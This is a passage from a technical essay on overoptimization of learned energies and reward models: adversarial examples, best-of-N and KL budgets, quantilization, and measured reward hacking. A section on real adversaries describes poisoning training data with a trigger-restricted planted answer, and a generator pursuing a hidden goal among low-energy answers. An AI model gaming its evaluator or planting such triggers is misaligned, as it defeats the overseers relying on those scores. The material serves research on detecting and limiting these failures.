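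| Largest change to a pixel | Share of successful attacks that are bugs |
|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% |
| 3/255 | 39.6% |
| 5/255 | 14.5% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% |

As with false minima, errors found in only one network suggest a lack of constraint, while errors shared across networks suggest a common cause. The smallest attacks therefore fit the extremal explanation best, while somewhat larger ones mostly exploit what the networks have in common. If learned energies behave the same way, averaging several networks would protect against small perturbations away from the data but not against larger ones.

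Some shared errors may also come from limited capacity. Networks often represent more features than they have dimensions, an arrangement called superposition, so the features overlap. Reading feature j then gives

a_j + Σ_(i≠j) a_i (v_j · v_i)

where a_i is the strength of feature i and v_i its direction. The second term works like crosstalk in a Hopfield network. In small linear networks, Stevinson and colleagues predicted the best attack from this overlap. The attacks that gradient search found matched the prediction closely, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) concludes from experiments on toy models and an image classifier that superposition is at least one cause of adversarial examples. More negative samples might then only shift the interference to other features.

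### Uncovered directions beside the data

An altered image can be close to a photograph and still lie outside the set of possible photographs. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, tested this with images of the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts, each randomly shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated. Because they generated the images themselves, they could compute the closest possible letter image to any altered one. For ordinary attacks, the closest image was almost always the original, so the attacks had moved the images off the data's surface, or manifold, at nearly a right angle.

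Stutz and colleagues then restricted the search to the manifold by letting it change only the shift, shear, scale and rotation. The search still found errors, though with more difficulty. As they increased the number of training images from 250 to 40,000, errors on the manifold became rarer along with ordinary test errors, so they regard them as plain generalization errors. Ordinary attacks succeeded about as often as before, and only adversarial training made a clear difference. The extremal explanation predicts that more data should help little in uncovered directions, while samples from those directions should help a lot.

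Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, show how such directions can be dangerous right at the data. Their network is

N(x) = Σ u_i · max(w_i · x, 0)

and training adjusts the weights w_i. The loss gradient for w_i is a combination of training inputs. If all inputs lie in a subspace, every update does too, and the part of w_i perpendicular to the data keeps its random starting value forever. With high probability, the network's slope perpendicular to the data is at least

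√(kℓ / (2md))

where ℓ of the d directions contain no data and k of the m neurons are active.

If 90% of the directions are empty and half the neurons are active, the slope comes to 0.47. An image of 3,072 numbers, each about 1 in size, has length 55. If the network's output for it is 3 and the slope stays constant, moving the image by about 6 reverses the answer, even though the movement has nothing to do with what the image shows. Smaller starting weights or a penalty on large weights reduce the effect.

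Real images lie fairly close to a subspace, though not entirely within it. Melamed and colleagues report that 216 of CIFAR-10's 3,072 directions contain 95% of the variance. The data vary slightly in the remaining directions, and *Adversarial Vulnerability as a Consequence of On-Manifold Inseparibility* (2024) argues that training converges much more slowly there. In a linear model with squared error, gradient descent needs about 100 times as many steps to fit a direction with a hundredth of the variance. *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability* (Haldar, Xing and Song, 2024) proves for two-layer networks that a larger gap between the dimension of the data and that of the surrounding space makes attacks easier without reducing accuracy on ordinary data.

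The extremal explanation can apply to errors close to the data, because in 3,072 dimensions the region the training data doesn't cover starts right beside every photograph. In the density functionals, it also started right beside the training densities. The explanation fails for errors on the data manifold that come from ordinary mistakes in generalization. It also fails for fragile patterns, unless we count an unfamiliar combination of familiar features as uncovered.

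### Does joining verifier and generator help?

Gladstone and colleagues argue that adversarial dynamics arise when one network generates answers and a separate one verifies them, because the generator can find bad answers that the verifier accepts. Their Energy-Based Transformers have no separate generator and instead produce an answer by following the gradient of the energy. They write that using one network for both generation and verification resolves the problem.

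The evidence is that selection by energy sometimes backfired early in training but became more reliable later. The gain from choosing among five predictions rose from 4–8% to 10–14%. This comparison of the same kind of model at different stages of training shows that more training helps, but a separate verifier might also improve with more training.

Following a single network's gradient can lead to that network's own errors. Attacks that use a classifier's own gradient are examples, as are the long sampling runs that ended in oversaturated images. Hill and colleagues tested JEM, one network that serves as both classifier and energy, and its accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 92.8% on ordinary images to 9.3% under attack. Gladstone and colleagues themselves compare their model to a generative adversarial network, in which a generator learns to fool a discriminator. In their comparison, the forward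 pass is the discriminator and the backward pass is the generator, so the contest still takes place, but within one network.

What probably helps is that training runs the model's own search and penalizes wrong results, which protects the energy about as far as that search goes. Two networks can have the same protection. In the adversarial training that Dai and Du describe, each update raises the energy of whatever the generator has just produced. The generator maximizes

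−(average energy of its samples) + (entropy of its samples)

where the entropy measures how spread out the samples are. For a fixed energy, the best generator by this standard samples exactly from the energy's distribution. Without the entropy term, it would return only the lowest point, false minimum or not. So it matters more whether the energy keeps learning from what the search finds than whether there are one or two networks.

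Combining the generator and verifier also has a drawback. The same energy guides the search and judges the result, so an error that attracts the descent also makes the wrong answer look good. A verifier trained on separate data might catch the error. A fair test of whether coupling helps would compare an Energy-Based Transformer with a separate generator and verifier of the same total size, trained on the same data, and increase the number of candidates for both. If coupling helps, the separate pair should start to get worse at a smaller number of candidates.

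Hill and colleagues' own defense used two networks, a standard classifier and an energy whose long runs produce realistic images. Under attack, the classifier alone had 0% accuracy. Running 1,500 Langevin steps on the attacked image first raised accuracy to 78.9%, or to 54.9% against an attack designed for this defense. The noise removes the attacker's changes while the energy keeps the image recognizable. Runs of up to 100 steps gave almost no protection, so here a longer run on a well-trained energy made the system safer.

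### When there is a real adversary

The failures of density functionals, image energies and translation models involved no agent with other aims. Gradient descent only moves toward lower energy. When two wrong answers have equal energy, which one it reaches depends only on the starting point and the slopes.

Poisoned training data could create a spurious minimum that poor coverage doesn't explain, because training sets the energy at exactly that point. Suppose a problem has 1,000 equally good answers and an attacker replaces 1% of the training examples with one chosen wrong answer. A model that learns these frequencies perfectly gives each good answer a probability of 0.099% and the planted one 1%. The planted answer then has the lowest energy by 2.3, so minimization always returns it, while sampling returns it only 1% of the time. Accidental errors would usually be spread over many bad answers,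 but an attacker can concentrate them on one. The attacker can also restrict the planted answer to problems with some rare feature, so that ordinary tests never reveal it.

The other possibility is that a trained component has an objective of its own. Manheim and Garrabrant describe an incentive as adding the regulator's metric, M_R, to the agent's existing goal, G_A, so that its new goal is G_A + M_R. A generator trained to produce low-energy answers fits this formula. If it has no other goal, G_A is zero and it is just a strong search, with the usual regressional and extremal failures. If training has also given it another goal, it can choose from the many low-energy answers those that serve that goal. This is one worry about building agents that maximize an evaluator's score.

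### What only the adversarial explanation predicts

If an agent is responsible for the errors, they should benefit it. Noise and poor coverage also produce wrong answers with low energy, but there is no reason to expect those answers to favor anyone. A test of this difference must compare wrong answers of similar energy, because all three explanations predict that strong search finds low energies.

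An agent can also do damage under very weak selection. In the example with G_A and X, 84% of the candidates served the agent after selection kept only the better half. Independent noise never makes selection worse than a random draw, and extremal failures usually require searching well beyond familiar candidates. Serious failures under selection as weak as best-of-2 would therefore be a reason to look for an agent, or for an energy that was never a good proxy.

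Adding the false minima to the training data should also have different effects under the two explanations. If poor coverage causes the failures, they should gradually become rarer or move to places unrelated to anyone's aims. If an agent is exploiting the errors and can observe the new energy, it would look for another error that serves the same aim.

Keeping the energy secret is a less decisive test. If a generator's wrong answers get low energy from the function it trained against but not from an equally accurate new one, they were optimized against the first. This doesn't show that the generator is an adversary, because an ordinary search with no aims of its own would produce the same result.

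To check whether the first prediction is usable, researchers could give a generator a harmless second aim, such as writing longer answers. They would then compare its wrong answers with wrong answers of equal energy from an ordinary search. If the generator's wrong answers are not noticeably longer, the method is too weak to detect an aim that nobody planted.

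## How much minimization is safe

The safe budget of a learned energy is how much optimization pressure can be applied before further search makes the answers worse. Noise, poor coverage and an agent with its own aims can all produce wrong answers with low energy. The safe budget is very different in each case, so a developer who misjudges the cause may stop far too early or far too late.

### What each explanation implies

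Light-tailed noise that is independent of the goal doesn't limit how much minimization is safe. The expected value of the goal keeps rising with the score, so only the available computation limits the search.

Poor coverage does set a limit, and for best-of-N we can calculate it in the worst case. Suppose a share δ of a generator's answers lies outside the covered region, and all of these are wrong but have lower energy than any other answer. Best-of-N then returns a wrong answer whenever at least one of them is among the N draws, which has probability

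1 − (1 − δ)^N

If a fraction δ = 1 in 10,000 of the generator's answers have spuriously low energy, the chance that N samples include at least one stays below 5% up to N = 512, which is a KL divergence of 5.2 nats from the generator. If better negative samples make such answers ten times rarer, N can be ten times larger, but that adds only 2.3 nats. No such formula exists for gradient descent, because it can reach answers that the generator would never produce. Its safe limit depends on how far it can move before it leaves the region covered by the training samples.

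Heavy-tailed errors can defeat a limit on KL divergence. If errors are normal with standard deviation σ, no search within K nats of the starting distribution can return answers with an average error above σ√(2K). Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove this bound for normally distributed rewards, and the same proof works for errors. But suppose the error exceeds x with probability 1/x³. Errors above a million then occur in one answer in 10^18. If we change the generator so that 0.1% of its answers come from this group, the average error rises by more than 1,000, but the KL divergence is only

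0.001 · ln(0.001 / 10^−18) + 0.999 · ln 0.999 ≈ 0.034 nats

This divergence is less than the 0.19 nats of best-of-2 sampling. With normal errors, the same divergence could raise the average error by at most 0.26 standard deviations. The score improves enormously, but the true goal is no better achieved because the error is independent of it. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart and conclude that a KL penalty does not prevent it.

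No fixed limit is safe against an agent that supplies the candidates and knows the limit. If the developer uses best-of-N, the agent can make one in every N of its answers harmful, with very low energy. Selection then returns a harmful answer 63% of the time for N = 1,000, 65% for N = 10 and 75% for N = 2, so reducing N does not help if the agent can adjust. A KL limit doesn't help either, because it restricts the distance from a distribution that the agent controls.

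### The curves of 2022

Gao and colleagues made the best-known measurements of a safe budget. Human ratings were too expensive for so many measurements, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. They labelled 100,000 pairs of responses according to which response the gold model scored higher, and trained smaller proxy reward models on these labels. They then optimized a language model's responses against each proxy and measured the results with the gold model.

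Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the original language model, and R the gain in average gold score. The curves that fitted best were

best-of-N: R = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b·ln d)

where a and b depend on the proxy and on the method. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N curve using data up to N = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to N = 60,000. They caution that the reinforcement learning curve probably fails near d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

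The peak of each curve is where its derivative is zero. For best-of-N the derivative is a − 2b·d, so the peak is at

d = a / (2b)

For reinforcement learning the derivative is a − b·ln d − b, so the peak is at

d = exp(a/b − 1)

For best-of-N with a = 1 and b = 0.25, the peak is at d = 2, or 4 nats, which corresponds to an N of about 150.

| N | KL divergence (nats) | Gain in gold score (standard deviations) |
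|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 4.0 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 16.0 | 0 |

The best N is very sensitive to b, and would fall from 147 to 73 if b were 10% larger. But the curve is so flat near the peak that a 10% error in b would reduce the gain by less than 1%, and even N = 1,000 reduces it by only 5%. A rough estimate of the budget is therefore good enough for average quality, but not if a few of the selected answers could do serious harm, because the average would not show them.

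The proxy's own score rises roughly in proportion to d. Gao and colleagues attribute the difference between its slope and the coefficient a to regressional Goodhart, and most of the coefficient b to extremal Goodhart, since optimization moves the responses away from the proxy's training data. This reading is reasonable, but the curve can't confirm it, because quality would also rise and then fall if wrong answers merely had more variable scores than right answers.

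If the reading is correct, retraining should extend the budget. Gao and colleagues consider k rounds of reinforcement learning with a new proxy in each, assuming that a and b stay the same and that the distances add up. The gain becomes

R = d(a − b·ln d + b·ln k)

Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at d = k·exp(a/b − 1), where k is the number of rounds and d is the distance, measured as the square root of the KL divergence. Four rounds would therefore allow four times the distance of one round, or 16 times the KL divergence. This relationship is expected to fail if the rounds become too short.

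A KL penalty was less useful. Many developers try to prevent overoptimization by subtracting a multiple of the KL divergence from the reward during reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues found that this had the same effect as stopping early in their experiments. Training settled at a smaller divergence, but the gold score at any given divergence was no better than without the penalty. They add that this result may depend on their training settings.

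### What later studies changed

These fits are from 2022 and use GPT-3-generation models. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits methods that train a language model directly on human preferences, so the peak remains even without a separate reward model. The curve's error was half that of a quadratic fit.

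Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how the coefficients depend on the amount of preference data. Aouad and colleagues propose one. In their model, each possible response has an independent, normally distributed reward with standard deviation σ, and a given prompt makes a share p of all responses relevant. A dataset of M comparisons involves at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. Nothing is known about the others, so the gain can't exceed what we would expect from the best of those 2pM. Together with the KL bound, this gives

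gain ≤ σ√(2·min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

A KL budget K much larger than ln(2pM) is therefore wasted. For best-of-N, K is about ln N − 1, so the largest useful N grows at most in proportion to the number of relevant comparisons. This matches the worst-case calculation above, where the budget in nats grew with the logarithm of coverage.

They tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they found the highest gold score that best-of-N reached with N up to 8,192. With the smallest proxy and noiseless labels, a curve in √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak, against 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. But a curve in ln M explained 99.0%, so the data clearly show that the peak grows slowly but don't establish the exact form of the growth.

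The theory explains why more search stops helping, but not why it does harm. In the model, a proxy that makes the best use of the comparisons gives every unfamiliar response an average score, but a real network extrapolates and may give some of them very high scores.

### Quantilization

Another approach limits how much more likely the search can make any answer than it was under a base distribution. Jessica Taylor's *Quantilizers* (2016) proposes a method that ranks the answers in the base distribution by score and returns a random one from the top fraction q.

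Let π₀(y) be the probability of answer y in the base distribution. The quantilizer gives y a probability of π₀(y)/q if it is in the top share and zero otherwise. For any cost c(y) that is never negative,

expected cost = Σ π_q(y) c(y) ≤ (1/q) Σ π₀(y) c(y)

where π_q is the quantilizer's distribution. The expected cost is therefore at most 1/q times that of the base distribution, whatever the errors in the score. If one base answer in a million is disastrous, a quantilizer with q = 1% returns a disastrous one at most once in 10,000 draws. To set the budget, the developer needs to know only how often ordinary answers are disastrous and how often would be acceptable.

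Best-of-N similarly makes no answer more than N times as likely, so its expected cost is at most N times the base cost. Drawing more answers raises this bound and makes best-of-N riskier. A quantilizer can draw more answers to make its ranking more precise without raising its bound. If it draws 10,000 answers instead of 1,000 and chooses at random from the best 100 instead of the best 10, the bound stays at 100 times the base cost.

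The quantilizer's guarantee depends on the base distribution. It is useful for a language model's responses, which are mostly decent. But a Sudoku with 50 empty cells has about 5 × 10^47 possible fillings, and only one is right. Almost all of the top 1% of random fillings would be wrong, and a q small enough to single out the right grid would loosen the bound by a factor of 5 × 10^47. Descent from random noise has the same problem, since a good answer is extremely improbable under the starting distribution.

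### Stopping at the training length

When descent or sampling starts from noise, the simplest limit is the number of steps used in training. If short-run training has converged, the theorem of Agoritsas and colleagues guarantees that samples taken after exactly that many steps match the data on certain averages. Applying this limit requires the same starting distribution and update rule as in training, but no access to the goal.

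Limiting minimization to the training length can be much too cautious. Chen and colleagues' Sudoku solver, for example, kept improving well beyond its training length. The limit can also be too permissive, because matching averages doesn't make every answer good, and the theorem doesn't cover problems unlike those in training. We would use the training length as a default and exceed it only after testing longer runs on problems with known answers.

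### Tuning N and softening the choice

If the developer can check some answers, a direct approach is to find the peak by measurement. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, do this with an algorithm called HedgeTune. Let r(u) be the average goal value of answers whose score exceeds a share u of all answers. The expected goal under best-of-N is the integral of r(u)·N·u^(N−1) from 0 to 1. Its derivative with respect to N is zero where

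∫ r(u) (1 + N ln u) u^(N−1) du = 0

HedgeTune estimates r from a sample of answers with known goal values and solves this equation.

The method relies on a theorem by Khalaf and colleagues that the expected goal has at most one turning point as N grows. By our calculation, the theorem needs a further condition. Suppose the top 0.01% of answers by score are right, the next 0.99% are wrong, the rest of the upper half are right, and the lower half are wrong. Best-of-N then picks a right answer 93% of the time at N = 6, 6% at N = 500 and 99% at N = 50,000, so the expected goal has two turning points. The theorem holds if r rises up to some score and falls after it. Otherwise, a solution of the equation may be a minimum, or a peak that is not the highest.

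Soft best-of-N keeps N fixed and makes the choice less greedy. It picks a candidate at random with probability proportional to exp(λ · score). At λ = 0 every candidate is equally likely, and as λ grows the method approaches ordinary best-of-N. With λ = 10 and 100 candidates whose scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the top candidate is chosen only about 10% of the time, so it usually does no damage if it is a false minimum, and the average choice still scores about 0.9. Khalaf and colleagues show that at the best λ, score and goal are uncorrelated among the answers the method returns.

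In one experiment, the proxy was accurate except on the top 5% of 60,000 responses, where a higher score meant a worse response. From about 50 candidates onward, soft selection with the best λ beat ordinary best-of-N by about 10%. With trained reward models, soft selection reached the peak and avoided the later decline. When a proxy disagreed with the goal throughout, the best λ was zero.

### Soft selection on a robot

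*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking...* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested soft selection on a simulated robot arm. A network proposed up to 75 short movement sequences, and a physics simulator predicted the result of each and scored it for safety and progress. The researchers then added known errors to the simulator, such as an arm that responded too strongly to commands.

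Across 60 tasks, raising N from 1 to 75 increased the share of episodes completed safely from 43.8% to 47.0% with the faulty simulators and to 49.8% with an accurate one. Results got worse on some tasks. In the hardest group of tasks near simulated people, safe completion with the over-responsive arm fell from 82% at N = 30 to 70% at N = 75.

| Error in the simulator | Safe completion, ordinary best-of-75 | Safe completion, best soft setting |
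|---|---|---|
| Arm responds too weakly | 48.7% | 53.0% |
| Arm responds too strongly | 47.8% | 52.2% |
| Noise in object positions | 44.5% | 45.8% |

Khattar and colleagues call this a modest improvement, and no single setting was best for every error. The evidence is also weaker than it looks, because with 600 episodes per figure a difference of 4 points is only about one and a half standard errors, and the last column reports the best of four settings.

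An episode also involves far more optimization than a single choice with N = 75. The robot chose again every five control steps for up to 200 steps, or up to 40 times. At 3.3 nats per choice, 40 choices add up to about 133 nats. The cost bound also compounds, because the probability of a whole sequence of actions can rise by a factor of up to 75^40. Limiting optimization in each choice therefore doesn't guarantee much about a long task.

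### Penalties for unfamiliar candidates

If poor coverage is the cause, a search should be able to go on safely as long as it avoids unfamiliar answers. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, provide the theory. Let ε² be the reward model's mean squared error on the generator's ordinary answers. Best-of-N makes any answer at most N times as likely, so the mean squared error of its choices is at most N·ε², and their average error is at most ε√N. Leaving out constants and a logarithm, and with rewards between 0 and 1, the shortfall from a good comparison policy is at most

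C/N + ε√N

C measures how rarely the generator produces the answers the comparison policy would give. If that policy always gives one answer, which the generator produces a tenth of the time, C is 10. The first term is the risk of not drawing a good answer, and the second is the risk of choosing a bad one. Their sum is smallest at N = (2C/ε)^(2/3), which is about 160 for C = 10 and ε = 0.01. Reducing the reward model's error to a tenth of that raises N to only about 740.

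Their alternative weights each answer by the amount its score exceeds a cutoff λ:

weight = max(0, (score − λ) / β)

Each answer's weight rises linearly with its score instead of exponentially. The weight never exceeds about 1/β, which limits how much any answer's probability can increase, as in quantilization. Once β is fixed, drawing more candidates can't push performance below a guaranteed level. With the best β, the shortfall is of order ε√C, and no method can guarantee a smaller order.

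The method amounts to penalizing the χ² divergence, which is half the average squared difference between 1 and the factor by which the search changes an answer's probability. This penalizes making very rare answers common much more heavily than a KL penalty does. The heavy-tailed policy with a KL divergence of 0.034 nats has a χ² divergence of about 5 × 10^11.

The method is hard to tune because the best β depends on ε and C, which the developer usually doesn't know. Huang and colleagues similarly point out that the safe N for best-of-N may be impossible to know for an individual prompt. The method can also be too conservative, because it penalizes every rare answer, including good ones. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, note that it seldom beats best-of-N with a well-chosen N.

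A method called caution estimates how unfamiliar each answer is. It trains a small network to predict the reward model's internal activations on ordinary answers from the generator. When the prediction is poor, the answer is probably unlike those in training, so the method subtracts a multiple of the prediction error from the score. Calculating this penalty doesn't require the correct answers.

They trained the small network on answers to grade-school math problems (GSM8K) and tested it on GSM8K, competition math (MATH-500) and a varied set of hard reasoning tasks (BIG-Bench Hard). Each cell in the table gives the peak accuracy followed by the accuracy at N = 512.

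| Problems | Reward model alone | Penalty alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% → 71.5% | 81.3% → 80.3% | 82.6% → 81.1% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5% → 8.5% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 12.3% → 10.1% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3% → 1.7% | 22.9% → 22.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |

On GSM8K, the penalty removed most of the decline. This is good evidence for the extremal explanation, since penalizing unfamiliar answers would not help if the errors were equally common everywhere. The weighting also didn't need careful tuning, since giving the penalty 60% to 80% of the total weight worked about equally well once both quantities were on the same scale.

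On the harder problems, the penalty alone did better than the combination, so there the reward model made the choice worse, and no budget can fix that. The penalty also seems to carry information of its own. Yu and colleagues discuss two examples from different problems. In one, the penalty counted against a wrong answer that was also not in the required format, and in the other, it favored a correct answer that was short and properly formatted. Some of the improvement may therefore come from favoring typical formatting, which could also lead to rejecting a correct but unusual answer.

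### Can the scores alone set a budget?

Yano and colleagues propose a stopping rule that doesn't require knowing the right answers. After at least 32 candidates, it fits two overlapping normal distributions to the scores and assumes that the group with the higher mean consists of right answers. If the other group has the larger spread, the rule calculates the number of candidates at which the top scores of wrong answers should catch up with those of right answers, and stops there. With a reward model whose accuracy often declined as candidates were added, the rule improved results on the affected problems and saved computation, but it did not improve accuracy on the other problems.

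The weak point is the assumption that the group with the higher mean score is right. If that group contains the wrong answers, the scores look the same but the advice is wrong. Any rule that uses only scores has this problem. Suppose the score equals the goal everywhere in one case, but in another it equals the goal only up to 3, and every answer with a higher score is harmful. If the scores have the same distribution in both cases, the rule must choose the same budget for both, although only the second needs a limit.

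A developer without access to the goal therefore needs other information to set a budget for minimization. Quantilization relies on the safety record of ordinary answers, stopping at the training length relies on the training procedure, and caution relies on the assumption that errors are more common among unfamiliar answers. Any of these can justify a budget, but only if its assumption holds for the system.

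A judge that takes more compute can sometimes stand in for the goal. Khalaf and colleagues suggest calibrating once with a stronger reward model that would be too slow for everyday use. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) surveys about 150 methods for judging robot behavior and finds that the faster a judge is and the less compute it takes, the less a high score reveals about the task. It lists three ways to test a judge: measure its agreement with human labels, measure the performance of a system trained on it, and search for inputs that it scores wrongly. The search is the most relevant test for deciding how much to minimize, because a judge can agree with people on ordinary examples and still fail at the extremes.

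When people can check answers, measuring the average takes fairly few checks. The developer can run the search at several budgets and check only the answers it returns. With 400 checks per budget, the standard error is at most 2.5 percentage points, which is small enough to find a clear peak. Rare disasters are much harder to rule out. If all 400 answers are harmless, the true rate of harmful ones could still be about 0.7%. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 checked answers, all of them harmless.

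## Safe budgets in more capable systems

A safe budget applies to one search procedure paired with one learned energy, and it may be wrong if developers replace either with a stronger version. The old budget tends to be too large for a better search, which gets further in the same number of steps. If the energy is better trained instead, the budget tends to be too small, because training has covered more of the answers that the search can reach.

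### Which grows faster?

Suppose an energy E = −y is reliable only between y = 0 and y = 2. Descent from y = 0 with a step size of 0.1 reaches the edge of this region after 20 steps. With a step size of 0.5 it reaches the edge after four, and a limit of 20 steps would let it continue to y = 10. Reinforcement learning has a similar problem. Gao and colleagues found that the KL divergence from the original model grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so doubling the steps roughly quadruples the divergence.

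Limits on the proxy's score may stay valid longer than limits on KL divergence as systems become more capable. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning and best-of-N looked much more alike when the gold score was plotted against the proxy score than when it was plotted against KL divergence. But a proxy score that is safe to reach by selecting among samples can still be unsafe to reach by gradient descent.

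A simple calculation shows how fast coverage has to grow. Suppose a generator produces one particular false minimum with probability q. Developers draw M answers during training, check them all, and correct the false minimum if it is among them. Users later draw N answers and keep the one with the lowest energy. They get the false minimum if training missed it and their own search finds it, which has probability

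(1 − q)^M · (1 − (1 − q)^N)

Training usually catches common false minima, and very rare ones seldom turn up in use, so the most dangerous value of q lies in between. At that value, the probability depends only on N/M.

| Answers drawn in use per answer checked in training (N/M) | Highest chance of returning the false minimum |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.4% |
| 0.1 | 3.5% |
| 1 | 25% |
| 10 | 72% |

To keep this risk constant, N can grow only in proportion to M, which matches the limit that Aouad and colleagues derived from a different model. In experiments, they found the same slow growth in peak reward with larger proxies, and also when noise had flipped a third of the labels.

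The table follows from its assumptions, but we can only conjecture that real systems behave this way. The calculation assumes that a correction never creates a new false minimum and that users have the same generator as the developers. A more capable generator might produce fewer bad answers of every kind, or it might get better at finding the bad answers with low energy, and we can only learn which effect is larger by measuring them.

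### Larger reward models, more data, larger policies

Gao and colleagues varied the reward model from 3 million to 3 billion parameters and kept the policy, the language model being optimized, at 1.2 billion. Larger reward models led to higher gold scores. For reinforcement learning, the coefficient a hardly changed, and the improvement came from a smaller b, the coefficient of the decline. The peak is at d = exp(a/b − 1), so small changes in b can move it substantially. With a = 1, lowering b from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from 7.4 nats to 20.

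More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Four passes over the same data was no better than one, while four times as much new data helped substantially. This fits the coverage explanation, although new data also averages out noise.

Surprisingly, policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their best gold score at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. The larger policy moved less far from its starting point in the same number of steps, so larger models don't always move further per step. Gao and colleagues tested only these two sizes, and they warn that their curves may not hold for models that can deliberately manipulate the reward model.

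Later results are mixed. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) lists evidence that a 6.9-billion-parameter model overoptimizes less than a 1-billion-parameter one when trained directly on preferences, but also evidence that more capable agents often exploit badly specified rewards. It adds that parameter count is an ambiguous measure of capability because developers usually increase the training data along with model size.

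### Judges that are accurate but train worse policies

The most detailed recent measurements come from creative writing. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained language models to judge which of two stories is better, then used those judgments to train policies. Some judges wrote out their reasoning before answering, while others answered directly. A 32-billion-parameter judge trained on readers' votes supplied the gold ratings.

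With a reasoning judge of 4 billion parameters, larger policies reached their best gold rating sooner.

| Policy size (parameters) | Step with the best gold rating |
|---|---|
| 0.6 and 1.7 billion | Near the end of the run, at about 460 |
| 4 billion | About 320 |
| 8 billion | About 130 |

A limit of 320 steps, tuned on the 4-billion-parameter policy, would have let the 8-billion-parameter policy train for 190 steps past its peak. But with a direct-answer judge of the same size, the 8-billion-parameter policy kept improving until step 450 and reached the highest rating in the study. The larger policy shortened the budget with only one of the two judges.

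Larger judges generally produced better policies, even when the judge was already larger than the policy. In a fit to 16 combinations, each doubling in the size of a direct-answer judge was associated with a gain of 136 Elo points, which corresponds to winning about 69% of comparisons. Each doubling in the size of the policy was associated with a gain of 176 points. These figures measure the quality of the best policies and don't show how long policies could be trained safely.

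A judge's accuracy on a fixed set of stories poorly predicted the quality of the policies trained against it. Reasoning judges were more accurate at every size, yet policies trained against direct-answer judges reached a higher peak in seven of eight matched comparisons. One reasoning judge produced better policies at 79.2% accuracy than after further training had raised its accuracy to 82.3%. Similarly, the learned density functionals that were most accurate on exact densities failed soonest under descent. A better objective therefore extends the budget only if it is better on the inputs the optimizer reaches.

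We should be careful in comparing the two kinds of judge, because they differed in training method as well as in reasoning, and the gold judge was itself a direct-answer model. When Raychev and colleagues asked a different model to compare the best stories, it preferred those from direct-answer training in only 42 of 80 cases. In one setting, 94% of the stories from direct-answer training began with the same line, so the gold rating may also have been a flawed proxy.

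*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that in tasks combining images and text, larger models hacked rewards less but still did so. At 32 billion parameters, a weak reward still pointed in the wrong direction on average. A reward that accounted for the correct answer worked much better, but the hacking rate was still 11.9%.

### Calibration under optimization

Developers usually measure a verifier's errors on a fixed set of examples, and Wan and colleagues explain why these measurements go out of date. One common safeguard is a conformal margin, an allowance around the verifier's score chosen so that the true result falls within it a stated share of the time, such as 90%. Developers calculate the margin from held-out examples with known results, and it remains valid while new examples come from the same distribution. Training a policy against the verifier shifts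 that distribution towards answers the verifier gets wrong, so a recalculated margin is valid only until the next round of training.

Selection alone can have a similar effect. In one of Khattar and colleagues' robot tasks, which involved placing a frying pan, raising N from 5 to 75 increased the faulty simulator's predicted reward from 0.12 to 0.20, but the reward for the same actions in an accurate simulator fell from just above zero to just below it.

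Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured the effect of training on medical and scientific questions. Each question had a rubric listing the criteria for a good answer, and a verifier decided which criteria an answer met. A panel of three stronger models checked the verdicts. At regular intervals, Mahmoud and colleagues counted how many of the verifier's newly credited criteria the whole panel rejected.

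| Verifier | Agreement with panel before training (medicine) | Wrong share of new credits (medicine) | Wrong share of new credits (science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | 39% → 65% | 63% → 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With the weaker verifier, the training reward kept rising to the end, but the policy's performance on a separate medical test peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed nearly the same growth in wrong credits as the main 7-billion-parameter policy, so verifier strength mattered much more than policy size.

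The weak verifier wrongly gave credit about seven times as often as the strong one, but the two made nearly the same mix of errors, and that mix hardly changed during training. The most common error was crediting a two-part criterion when the answer met only one part. This looks more like a policy learning to exploit errors that were already common than a search reaching an uncovered region, so the extremal explanation probably accounts for only part of this failure.

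A stronger verifier can't repair a poor rubric. Judges who saw the rubric preferred the trained policy, but those who didn't preferred the original model. The trained policy's answers were more complete but less accurate and less concise.

### What the training record can reveal

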